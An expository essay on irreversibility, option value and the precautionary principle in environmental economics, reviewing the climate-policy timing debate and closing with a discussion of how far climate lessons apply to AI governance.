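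Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply the same idea to a substance whose harm builds up with use. People can consume it now or later, and the total damage depends on how much accumulates and how toxic it turns out to be. They compare two societies that have the same beliefs about toxicity today, one of which expects its scientists to learn more, and ask whether that society should consume less in the meantime.

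The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. Better science will let them adjust their later consumption to the true risk, so they can expect to be better off, which makes them less worried about the future and more willing to consume now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect, and its strength depends on risk aversion. But later consumption will also vary more with what scientists learn, which makes the future less predictable today. People who respond to an uncertain future by saving, a tendency economists call prudence, will consume less now.

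For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, Gollier and colleagues prove that the precautionary effect is the stronger one only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a standard family of utility functions, one number γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, describes a person's attitude to risk. At consumption level c, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. If γ is exactly 1 (logarithmic utility), the two effects cancel and the prospect of better science makes no difference. If γ is more than 1, people should consume more now because they expect to know more later.

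That result makes it hard to derive caution from theory alone. Gollier and colleagues report that statistical estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. They also show that there is no general rule outside a restricted class of utility functions, because there is always one risk for which better information calls for less consumption and another for which it calls for more.

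Irreversibility favors lower early consumption, but not always strongly enough to outweigh the opposing effect of expected learning. Gollier and colleagues added a constraint that nobody can remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays. In their simulations with γ at 0.5, going from no learning to the fastest learning they considered cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ at 1, learning reduced early consumption only when it was fast enough for the constraint to matter. With γ at 2, the effects of learning and irreversibility opposed each other, so extra learning sometimes lowered early consumption and sometimes raised it.

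Narain and colleagues think this literature has made the case for caution look weaker than it is. They argue that Gollier and colleagues' condition guarantees more caution but isn't necessary for it, so a case can fail the condition and still call for restraint. They also question whether risk aversion explains why information can reduce flexibility. In standard models, the same number describes how much people dislike both risk and uneven spending over time. When Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations of the savings problem, information reduced flexibility only if people were unwilling to shift spending between periods, regardless of how much they disliked risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds a more intuitive test, under which learning favours keeping options open if information becomes more valuable the more flexibility one has.

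The reply narrows the disagreement but does not remove it. Both groups accept that some people should hold back less when they expect to learn more, though Narain and colleagues mainly say that such people are a special case. Arrow and Fisher's result holds for a government deciding whether to allow one irreversible release whose benefits simply add up over time. But when a government is deciding how much of something to allow each year, expecting to know more later is not by itself a reason for a stricter limit now.

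### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Officials rarely calculate option values and are more likely to cite the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against possible harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ greatly in strength.

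The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is the Rio Declaration, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The two-period example fits this version well, since a 20 percent chance of harm justifies holding back even though the harm is far from certain. But the Declaration does not mention learning, which makes waiting valuable in the example. Gollier and colleagues interpret it as claiming that a society that expects scientific progress should take at least as much care today as one that doesn't. Read that way, the principle holds only under the conditions they identified. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the link from uncertainty to flexibility has a "weak economic basis" because of these other effects.

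Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. A meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced the best-known one in 1998. It also calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if the causal links are not fully established. In an article published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein points out that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

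Read literally, the strong version would require the government to hold back the technology in the example if its maker could not rule out harm, however unlikely. At a 5 percent chance of harm, the expected value is 16 for adopting immediately and 9.5 for waiting for the study, so waiting would lose 6.5. If no study could ever settle the question, the government would have to refuse the technology permanently, even if adopting it had a high expected value.

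Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A regulator who keeps an untested drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. If any threat of harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. The same is true of the technology in the example if its benefit of 10 per period consists of lives saved.

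Sunstein gives a mostly psychological explanation of why so many people think the principle gives clear advice. People feel losses from the status quo more keenly than gains they never had, so the side effects of a new drug count for more with them than the deaths it would have prevented. They tend to assume that nature is benign. They also worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and overlook less vivid ones, such as heat waves. Each of these habits hides some of the risks, so people see only one side of the question and the principle seems to settle it. Some people also invoke the principle to protect themselves from competition. Sunstein mentions European farmers who appeal to precaution against American competitors growing genetically modified crops, and Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also warn that it can serve protectionism.

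Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has attacked a caricature. On his account, the strong principle shifts the burden of proof, so that firms have to research the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. It doesn't demand the elimination of all risk or ignore trade-offs. This has something in common with the option-value argument, because waiting is worthwhile only if somebody studies the risks, and a company that cannot sell its product until it has evidence of safety has a strong reason to pay for that research. The reply is less successful against the charge of paralysis, because a regulator still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that means comparing the risks of approval with the risks of refusal.

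### Limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm

Another way to avoid paralysis is to apply the principle to fewer threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes, starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is far too cautious as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on which of two situations arises, maximin favors the first, even if the chance of getting only 5 is one in a hundred.

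Gardiner therefore confines it to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. First, nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence. Second, the decision-makers care relatively little about possible gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Third, the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Fourth, the threats are realistic rather than purely imaginary. Buying insurance is one of his everyday examples.

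These conditions answer Sunstein's objection when one option could end in disaster and the other guarantees a tolerable outcome. Gardiner's principle then supports choosing the second option, even though it has some risks. The principle also applies when the probabilities are unknown, which makes the option-value calculation impossible because E[max(X, 0)] depends on them. It would not apply to the two-period example, because the government there knows that the chance of harm is 20 percent and cares about every unit of benefit.

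The choice of cautious rule also matters. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks this would save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does.

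| | The iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, while the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. If the authorities instead want to minimise their greatest possible regret, meaning how far their result falls short of the best they could have achieved in the same situation, they should add the iron. Adding it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding it. Both rules are compatible with "better safe than sorry", but Hansson thinks that maximin captures what precaution means, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution.

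Sunstein himself accepts a principle limited to irreversible harm. In his later essay, he argues that governments should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open when they are uncertain about a harm that would be irreversible and large enough to matter. He bases this on Arrow and Fisher, so the size of the premium depends on the same things as in the two-period example, including how likely the government is to learn something useful. The principle is less useful when acting and waiting could both cause irreversible harm, because the premiums on each side may cancel out. Gardiner's principle has a similar limit. If the cautious option could also end in catastrophe, it no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, and the government has to judge which disaster is more likely using the same poor evidence that made it turn to precaution.

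## What has the climate debate settled about acting early?

Economists have worked through the argument from irreversibility most fully for climate change, where acting and waiting both have consequences that are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air and leaves it slowly. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain there for several thousand years. This favours cutting emissions early, because a government that delays and then learns that warming is worse than it thought cannot take back what it emitted in the meantime. But cuts also cost money that nobody can recover, for instance when a power company scraps a working coal plant. The chance that warming will turn out to be mild, making such a loss unnecessary, is a reason to wait.

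Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the two effects "sunk benefits" and "sunk costs". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, which makes a policy look better than it is where sunk costs are left out and worse where sunk benefits are. Each side of the decision therefore has a quasi-option value, and the net effect depends on which is larger.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed this tension. In his earlier work, as Pindyck summarises it, a society with no sunk costs should emit less at first if it expects to learn faster, which agrees with Arrow and Fisher. Once part of the cost of cutting emissions is sunk, expecting to learn faster can justify either higher or lower early emissions.

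### Which irreversibility is stronger?

Waiting is clearly the better choice in Pindyck's model. Suppose each ton of a pollutant in the air does $20 of damage a year, a figure that fluctuates by about 20 percent annually but is not expected to rise or fall on average. Emissions are 300,000 tons a year, 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant decays annually, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The government can stop all emissions permanently for $2 billion.

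Stopping now would prevent $2.5 billion of future damage, a net gain of $0.5 billion. The option to stop later, once the damage is clearer, is worth more, at $0.78 billion. The government does better to wait until damage reaches $32 a ton, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour stopping at any damage above $16.

Under uncertainty, the threshold is the ordinary $16 multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the damage fluctuates (it is not the γ that measured risk aversion earlier). Here γ is 2, so uncertainty doubles the threshold. If the fluctuations were 40 percent a year, the threshold would be about $60. If the pollutant never decayed, the ordinary threshold would fall to about $11 and the threshold under uncertainty to about $21. Permanent pollution is therefore a reason to act sooner in this model, but uncertainty still roughly doubles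 the threshold.

Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to the cost of an entire future path of cuts, while waiting another month commits it only to that month's emissions. His reasoning assumes that every cost of the policy is sunk, which he concedes may be extreme. A government can repeal a carbon tax, but that won't restore a power plant already scrapped because of it. In a companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

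More uncertainty can also favour acting. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, assume that people are unsure how much pollutant will accumulate, and that damage rises faster than the amount. If damage is the square of the stock, a stock of exactly 10 does 100 units of damage, while a stock equally likely to be 5 or 15 does 125 on average. When uncertainty is small, either the irreversibility of the pollution or that of the spending to reduce it can dominate. When uncertainty is large enough, expected damage exceeds the fixed cost of cutting emissions, and the government should cut them immediately.

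Pindyck also tried squared damage with an uncertain stock, and still found that uncertainty favours delay. His result differs from Saphores and Carr's because his fluctuations are the same size however large the stock is, so they add the same expected damage whether or not anyone cuts emissions. In Saphores and Carr's model the fluctuations grow with the stock, so cutting emissions also reduces the uncertainty. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, produced both effects in a single model. More volatile damage costs lead a government to act later on average, while a steeper trend in those costs, which could run either up or down, leads it to act sooner.

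The prospect of learning more about warming doesn't settle whether to act early either. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming fails both of Epstein's sufficient conditions for better information to favour restraint. They found a different sufficient condition. Times Higher Education reported that the brothers claimed it might be beneficial to increase emissions, and that Alistair Ulph warned that higher fuel prices could be "politically very dangerous". Their result leaves no general proof that expected learning calls for deeper cuts, but it doesn't prove the opposite, so the answer depends on estimates of damage and of people's preferences.

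Economists disagree partly because they define irreversible emissions differently. Kolstad and the Ulphs mean that nobody can later emit less than zero. This limit constrains a society only if bad news would make it want to pull carbon out of the air. For most targets discussed in the 1990s it would not, since emissions were still far above zero and could be cut instead. Narain and Fisher mean that the gas doesn't decay.

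They also added a catastrophe that becomes more likely as the gas accumulates. Under these assumptions, they found that, roughly, the permanence of the gas affects the best rate of emissions more than sunk capital does, but their model left out learning. When the same two economists included it in Fisher and Narain (2003), *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, sunk capital had a much stronger effect than the permanence of the gas in their numerical results. This literature does not clearly favor either side, because the answer depends on assumptions that the evidence does not yet settle.

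### The timing dispute of 1996 and 1997

A more practical version of the question is how to reach a given goal most cheaply. Suppose governments want to keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below a ceiling, measured in parts per million (ppm). The level was just under 280 ppm before industrialisation and 354 ppm in 1990. A ceiling roughly fixes how much more carbon the world can emit in total, so the choice is how to spread those emissions over time.

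Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, favoured using much of the carbon budget early. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had published a path to a CO2 concentration of 550 ppm on which emissions never exceeded 9 billion tonnes of carbon a year. According to *Technological Change and the Timing of Mitigation Measures* (1998), Wigley and colleagues thought that such paths required overly drastic short-term cuts. On their alternative path, emissions stay close to business as usual for the first decades and then fall steeply.

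The case for delaying emissions cuts rested on several arguments. Owners could run existing power stations until they wore out, and later cuts would use better technology. Discounting makes a distant expense smaller in today's money. Oceans and plants also have longer to absorb carbon emitted early, so total emissions can be slightly higher. The environmental harm from delay looked modest, because by 2100 the early and late routes to 550 ppm of carbon dioxide differed by at most 0.2°C in temperature and 4 centimetres in sea level.

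Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing two assumptions. First, they made it expensive to cut quickly. In their model, the cost in any year is proportional to

x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the increase in that share during the year, and D is the number of years that the energy system takes to change. The second term is the cost of haste. If a country raises its cut from zero to 20 percent in equal yearly steps, doing so in ten years instead of twenty doubles the total of this second term.

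Existing models implied a D of about 20 years, roughly the life of cars and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic. Buildings and roads last longer than cars, and without special policies new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1 percent to 50 percent of their potential.

Second, they assumed that nobody yet knows the right ceiling, which could be 450, 550 or 650 ppm with equal probability, and that governments would find out in 2020. The table shows the cheapest cut in global emissions by 2020 in each case, compared with no climate policy. The last column shows the extra cost of a strict ceiling if governments started in 2020 instead of 1997.

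| Years for the energy system to change; discount rate | Ceiling known to be 450 ppm | Ceiling known to be 550 ppm | Ceiling unknown until 2020 | Extra cost of delay at 450 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years; 3% | 24% | 7% | 14% | 70% |
| 50 years; 5% | 20% | 4% | 11% | 72% |
| 20 years; 3% | 23% | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 20 years; 5% | 19% | 3% | 9% | 32% |

If the ceiling is known to be 550 ppm, the model supports only small early cuts, much as Wigley and colleagues had argued. If 550 ppm is instead the average of three possible ceilings, the best early cut at least doubles, because cutting too little is a much more costly mistake than cutting too much. In the second row, the best cut is 4 percent for a known ceiling of 550 ppm, 3 percent for 650 ppm and 20 percent for 450 ppm. A country that plans for 550 ppm will therefore have cut slightly too much if the ceiling turns out to be 650 ppm,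 but far too little if it turns out to be 450 ppm.

Hourcade (2010) later gave the same account of why the two papers disagree. With a known target, the cost of scrapping equipment early justifies leaving most of the effort until later. With an uncertain target, discovering late that the target is strict is expensive because the energy system changes slowly. This inertia raises the cost of both early cuts and late, hurried ones. Without it, a government could switch to a stricter path whenever it learned that one was needed.

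Slow learning strengthens the case for caution here, although it weakened that case in the earlier example of the technology and the study. If governments learn the ceiling in 2035 instead of 2020, the best early cut in the first row rises from 14 to 21 percent, because they have to keep 450 ppm within reach for another fifteen years.

The IPCC's *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks* points out an important limitation of this result. The model requires governments to meet the ceiling at any cost once they know it. A real government that found 450 ppm ruinously expensive might settle for 500. If it could do that, it would have less reason to prepare for the strictest case, though it would have to live with the extra warming.

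In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments adopted something close to the strict case. They aimed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, which is probably at least as demanding as 450 ppm. On Ha-Duong and colleagues' main hedging paths, the world would have emitted between 9.6 and 10.1 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020, then cut emissions steeply if the ceiling proved strict. The *Global Carbon Budget 2025* projected that fossil emissions would still be rising in 2025, to about 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon.

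Negative emissions are no longer a remote possibility. Wigley (2019) noted that the 1996 paper's path to 350 ppm already overshot the target and needed a short period of negative emissions, and that the 1.5°C target may need them too. The constraint that Kolstad and the Ulphs studied had little effect on most paths of the 1990s, but it now matters. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but they are so expensive that past emissions are very hard to reverse on a large scale.

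Recent estimates of the cost of delay are also high. Energy Innovation's *Cost of Delay* estimates that an American programme started in 2030 would cost 72 percent more than one started in 2021 that achieves the same total emissions cut by 2050. Such figures apply only if a country keeps its target after falling behind. A country that relaxes its target spends less on the transition but suffers more climate damage.

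### Carbon lock-in

An energy system takes fifty years to change, even though most of its machines wear out sooner. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) attributes this to technologies and institutions developing together. Cars need roads and filling stations. Governments build the roads, often with money from fuel taxes, and better roads make cars more useful. Towns then spread out because planners and residents assume people can drive. Unruh calls the result a techno-institutional complex. It combines the mechanisms that kept the railway gauge and the coal wagons in place, but it affects nearly every part of an economy, and a clean replacement may fail even if it is cheaper to run.

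Researchers measure the physical part of lock-in as committed emissions, the amount existing equipment will release if it runs for a normal lifetime. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) put the total at 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with nearly 200 billion more from power plants then planned. The *Global Carbon Budget 2025* estimated that about 170 billion tonnes could still be emitted with an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Countries were still adding to the commitment in 2024, when China started building 94.5 gigawatts of coal power, the most since 2015, according to an early 2025 report by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor.

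The word "committed" can mislead, because an owner can close a coal plant early or run it less. Its future emissions can therefore still be avoided, at a cost, but once released they are practically irreversible. Preventing them is cheapest before anyone builds the plant, which is why Ha-Duong and colleagues emphasize the carbon content of new and replacement investments. Acting early on those investments does not require scrapping existing plants.

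The fall in the cost of clean energy has made it cheaper to cut emissions. In *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*, published in 2025, the International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants had fallen by about 90 percent since 2010. It also found that 91 percent of the renewable capacity that came into service in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. These figures leave out some of the cost of providing power when there is little sun or wind, but batteries have also become much cheaper.

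If a solar farm costs less than a coal plant, its owner will not regret the investment even if warming turns out to be mild. In that case, the sunk-cost argument for waiting is weak for new power stations. It is stronger for cement, steel and aviation, where clean methods usually still cost more, and for closing existing plants early.

Both sides of the timing dispute can cite the fall in costs. Wigley and colleagues correctly expected later cuts to be cheaper, but time alone did not make solar power cheap. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed about 60 percent of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to private research, economies of scale and manufacturing experience, all of which a growing market encourages. Governments helped create that market by subsidising early buyers.

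The prospect of cheaper technology doesn't always justify deeper early cuts in emissions. Schwoon and Tol built a model in which costs fall with experience but the energy system changes slowly. In that model, experience had a small and perhaps even negative effect on how much to cut at first. A country may do better to buy enough of a promising technology to bring its price down than to force every industry to cut at once.

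### Tipping points and fat tails

The dispute over timing took the ceiling as given, but somebody has to choose it, and average damage may be a poor guide if the climate can change abruptly. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe a small-scale case, a lake that takes in too many nutrients. Algae spread and the trout decline. The trout recover if the authorities stop the pollution soon enough, though perhaps only after many years. But once another species has taken their place, the trout may not return even when the water is nearly as clean as before.

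Scientists call a threshold of this kind a tipping point. Where one exists, another year of emissions may do far more damage than the year before. The chance of disaster also depends on what people do, so cutting emissions reduces that chance as well as the eventual cost of the damage. But Fisher and Hanemann note that the same reasoning can favour doing nothing if a system can no longer recover. The case for acting quickly is strongest just before a threshold, but nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are.

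The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. It put that threshold at about 1.2°C of warming, within a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and the world had warmed by about 1.4°C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) had given a best estimate of 1.5°C for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, again with wide ranges. The ice would take centuries or millennia to melt, so warming could pass the point of no return long before most of the harm arrived.

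Economists disagree about how much tipping points should raise the price of carbon. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016) modelled five tipping points that can set each other off, which raised the estimated damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide from $15 to $116. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz and colleagues, 2021) combined published estimates for eight tipping points and found that they raise the damage by about 25 percent, with a one-in-ten chance that they more than double it. Part of the gap arises because Cai and colleagues assume that people strongly dislike risk. Both groups had to rely on rough guesses about what a collapsed ice sheet or a halted ocean current would cost.

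Martin Weitzman took the problem of poorly known extremes further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). A probability distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. Suppose too that an extra loaf of bread is worth a hundred times as much to people who consume a tenth as much. Each step is then a tenth as likely as the last, but the loaf is worth a hundred times as much. Each step therefore adds ten times more than the last to the expected value of having a loaf in reserve, and the total grows without limit.

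Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. It implies that society should give up almost anything today to insure itself against the worst cases, unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad they can be. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that limit, for which there is little evidence. Weitzman's point was that cost-benefit analyses seem more precise than they are when they leave out the worst cases, not that people should spend everything on the climate.

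William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He also argued that extreme risks are less alarming if society can learn and change course before the worst happens. But inertia may make that impossible, since a society that takes fifty years to change its energy system may see the danger clearly and still be unable to avoid it. Another difficulty with the theorem is that pandemics and other dangers may also have fat tails, and a society cannot give up almost everything to prevent each of them.

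The evidence on extreme warming has improved somewhat. Weitzman interpreted the studies of his day as implying about a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that this warming would be between 2 and 5°C. The newer range makes the most extreme outcomes less plausible, though it is little help in estimating how much damage 5°C would do.

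### Should a carbon price rise or fall?

These arguments also affect how a carbon price should change over time. In most economic models, it starts low and rises. If the world can emit only a fixed amount of carbon, the cheapest plan is one where the last tonne cut at each date costs the same after discounting. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a price of $50 today then rises to about $133 in twenty years. When economists set the price equal to the damage from an extra tonne, it usually rises because an extra tonne does more damage in a richer and warmer world. Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017) estimates that damage at $31 a ton in 2015, growing by about 3 percent a year.

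Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, got the opposite result, a carbon price that starts high and is expected to fall, by treating carbon in the air as a risky asset. Investors pay extra for assets that hold their value in a crisis, and cutting emissions is attractive for a similar reason, since it is worth most if the climate turns out to be dangerous. This insurance is most valuable now, when people know least about the damage and have the most time to prevent it. The expected price falls over time because the insurance becomes less valuable as people learn more, and because better technology makes cuts cheaper.

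Daniel and colleagues' model, like Narain and colleagues' simulations, separates dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time. In models that use one number for both, a high number means that people want to avoid risk, which favours early cuts, but also that they object to making sacrifices for richer descendants, which favours late ones. With the two separated, greater dislike of risk clearly raised the initial carbon price. In the main case, even one year's delay led to annual consumption losses of more than 2 percent, and the loss grew roughly with the square of the delay.

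The price falls only on average across possible futures, and it can rise if new evidence shows that damage will be worse than expected. A government that adopted such a policy would therefore need to be able to raise or lower the price, and Kolstad's temporary tax is attractive because it allows this. In practice, voters may resist a high price that arrives suddenly, and firms may postpone a costly change if they expect the price to drop. Daniel and colleagues also note that their results are sensitive to the inputs, so the size of the initial price is less certain than the reason for the falling path.

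### What still depends on discounting

Few economists now defend waiting to act until the damage is certain. Even on Nordhaus's rising path, the carbon price starts above zero. There is also little dispute that governments should give early attention to long-lived investments and revise their policies as evidence arrives. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how strict the first measures should be. The answer depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which analysts reduce the weight of future costs and benefits.

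Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $52 today at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about $8 at 5 percent. At 1.4 percent, roughly the rate in the British government's *Stern Review* of 2006, it is worth $249. For this reason Nicholas Stern could call for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus, who used a rate closer to what investors earn, recommended a gradual start.

The choice of discount rate matters much less once governments have fixed a ceiling, because they no longer have to weigh distant damage against the cost of preventing it. In Ha-Duong and colleagues' first two rows, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent lowers the best early cut for 450 ppm only from 24 to 20 percent. The rate matters much more when analysts use damage to set the price. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120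 with a rate of 2.5 percent and $340 with a rate of 1.5 percent. Fixing a ceiling avoids this sensitivity, but people who care less about the distant future will probably prefer a higher one.

The disagreement is partly ethical. The discount rate reflects how much richer people expect their descendants to be, but also whether a person's welfare should count for less just because that person will live later. Stern thought it should count almost equally. Nordhaus preferred to infer the rate from how people save and invest. Weitzman argued that fat tails could easily matter more than the choice of discount rate, though his result depends on a judgement about how bad the worst case can be.

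Experts disagree less than the quarrel between Stern and Nordhaus suggests. Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median recommended discount rate for long-term public projects was 2 percent, and 92 percent of respondents were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. But within that range, the present value of $1,000 of damage a century away varies from about $370 to $52.

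## How far does the climate comparison carry over to AI?

Most people who compare AI with climate change set aside the economists' models and draw a simpler lesson. The lesson is usually that governments should not repeat a mistake, though people disagree about what the mistake was.

### What people have used the comparison to argue

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues wrote that societies had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They judged that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, published in Resources, reaches a similar conclusion through Weitzman's argument about fat tails. It calls AI "climate change on steroids" because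 the worst harms could arrive within several years. Weitzman's argument has the same weakness for AI as for climate, because its conclusion depends on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts more weight on ignored warnings. It compares people who dismiss the dangers of AI with climate deniers, whose influence delayed government action. But the consensus these sceptics are said to reject is that of "the AI Safety community", which people tend to join because they are already worried.

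Others expect AI companies to resist regulation as oil companies did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that energy companies accurately predicted global warming in their own research from the 1960s to the 1980s, while telling the public that the science was uncertain. It uses the episode to argue that outsiders should assess risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries followed over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. They quote three demands for more evidence without names and ask readers to guess the speakers. These are a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer opposing climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024. The demands are clearly similar, but the same words can be an excuse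 in one dispute and a fair objection in another. The oil companies were dishonest because their own research contradicted what they said in public. We can't tell from the wording of such demands whether AI companies are hiding something similar, which is a good reason to make them disclose what they know.

The evidence on industry influence is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on federal AI policy and found that businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Formal comments are only one channel of influence, however, and Casper and colleagues point out that most academic computer scientists have at some time taken money or a job from a large technology company. Yet AI companies have also asked the federal government to intervene, as Resources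 notes, whereas the oil companies played down the danger of climate change.

Some papers use the comparison more constructively, to propose a scientific panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Commission on Frontier AI along the lines of the IPCC. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researchers Pouget and Dennis, who regard shared scientific understanding as a "precondition for progress" on climate change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference organise the work. The IPCC may be too slow a model, since it has produced six assessments in 37 years. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that governments with an interest in low estimates had put pressure on the IPCC, and that its reports had understated the pace of change.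 AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to push for low estimates too.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had argued that the slow response to climate change was a reason to move faster on AI. But by February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, he was citing it as a reason for pessimism. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that this seems very difficult: "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation." If diplomacy on AI is also slow, that is a reason to start talks early, but they may still finish too late.

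### Measuring and predicting the danger

Scientists can measure how much carbon dioxide is in the air, and governments can use the figure to estimate how much more the world can emit before it passes a given ceiling. AI has no comparable figure. The closest is the amount of computation used to train a model, which is fairly easy to count, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a poor proxy for risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests of the models themselves can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

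This weakens the case for any particular limit on AI development, because nobody can say with confidence where to set it. Another year of emissions always adds to warming, but next year's AI models might add no risk of catastrophe or a great deal.

But the lack of a measure is a reason to hurry with rules that produce information. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it makes process rules more urgent. If a register of large models turns out to be unnecessary, it will have done little harm beyond giving some companies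 extra paperwork.

Even a good measure can mislead campaigners. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent years in climate work, describes how many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain that it had not lost. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren notes that climate and AI safety campaigners both use doom-laden language. Anyone who announces a date for AI risks the same embarrassment, and has less science to support it.

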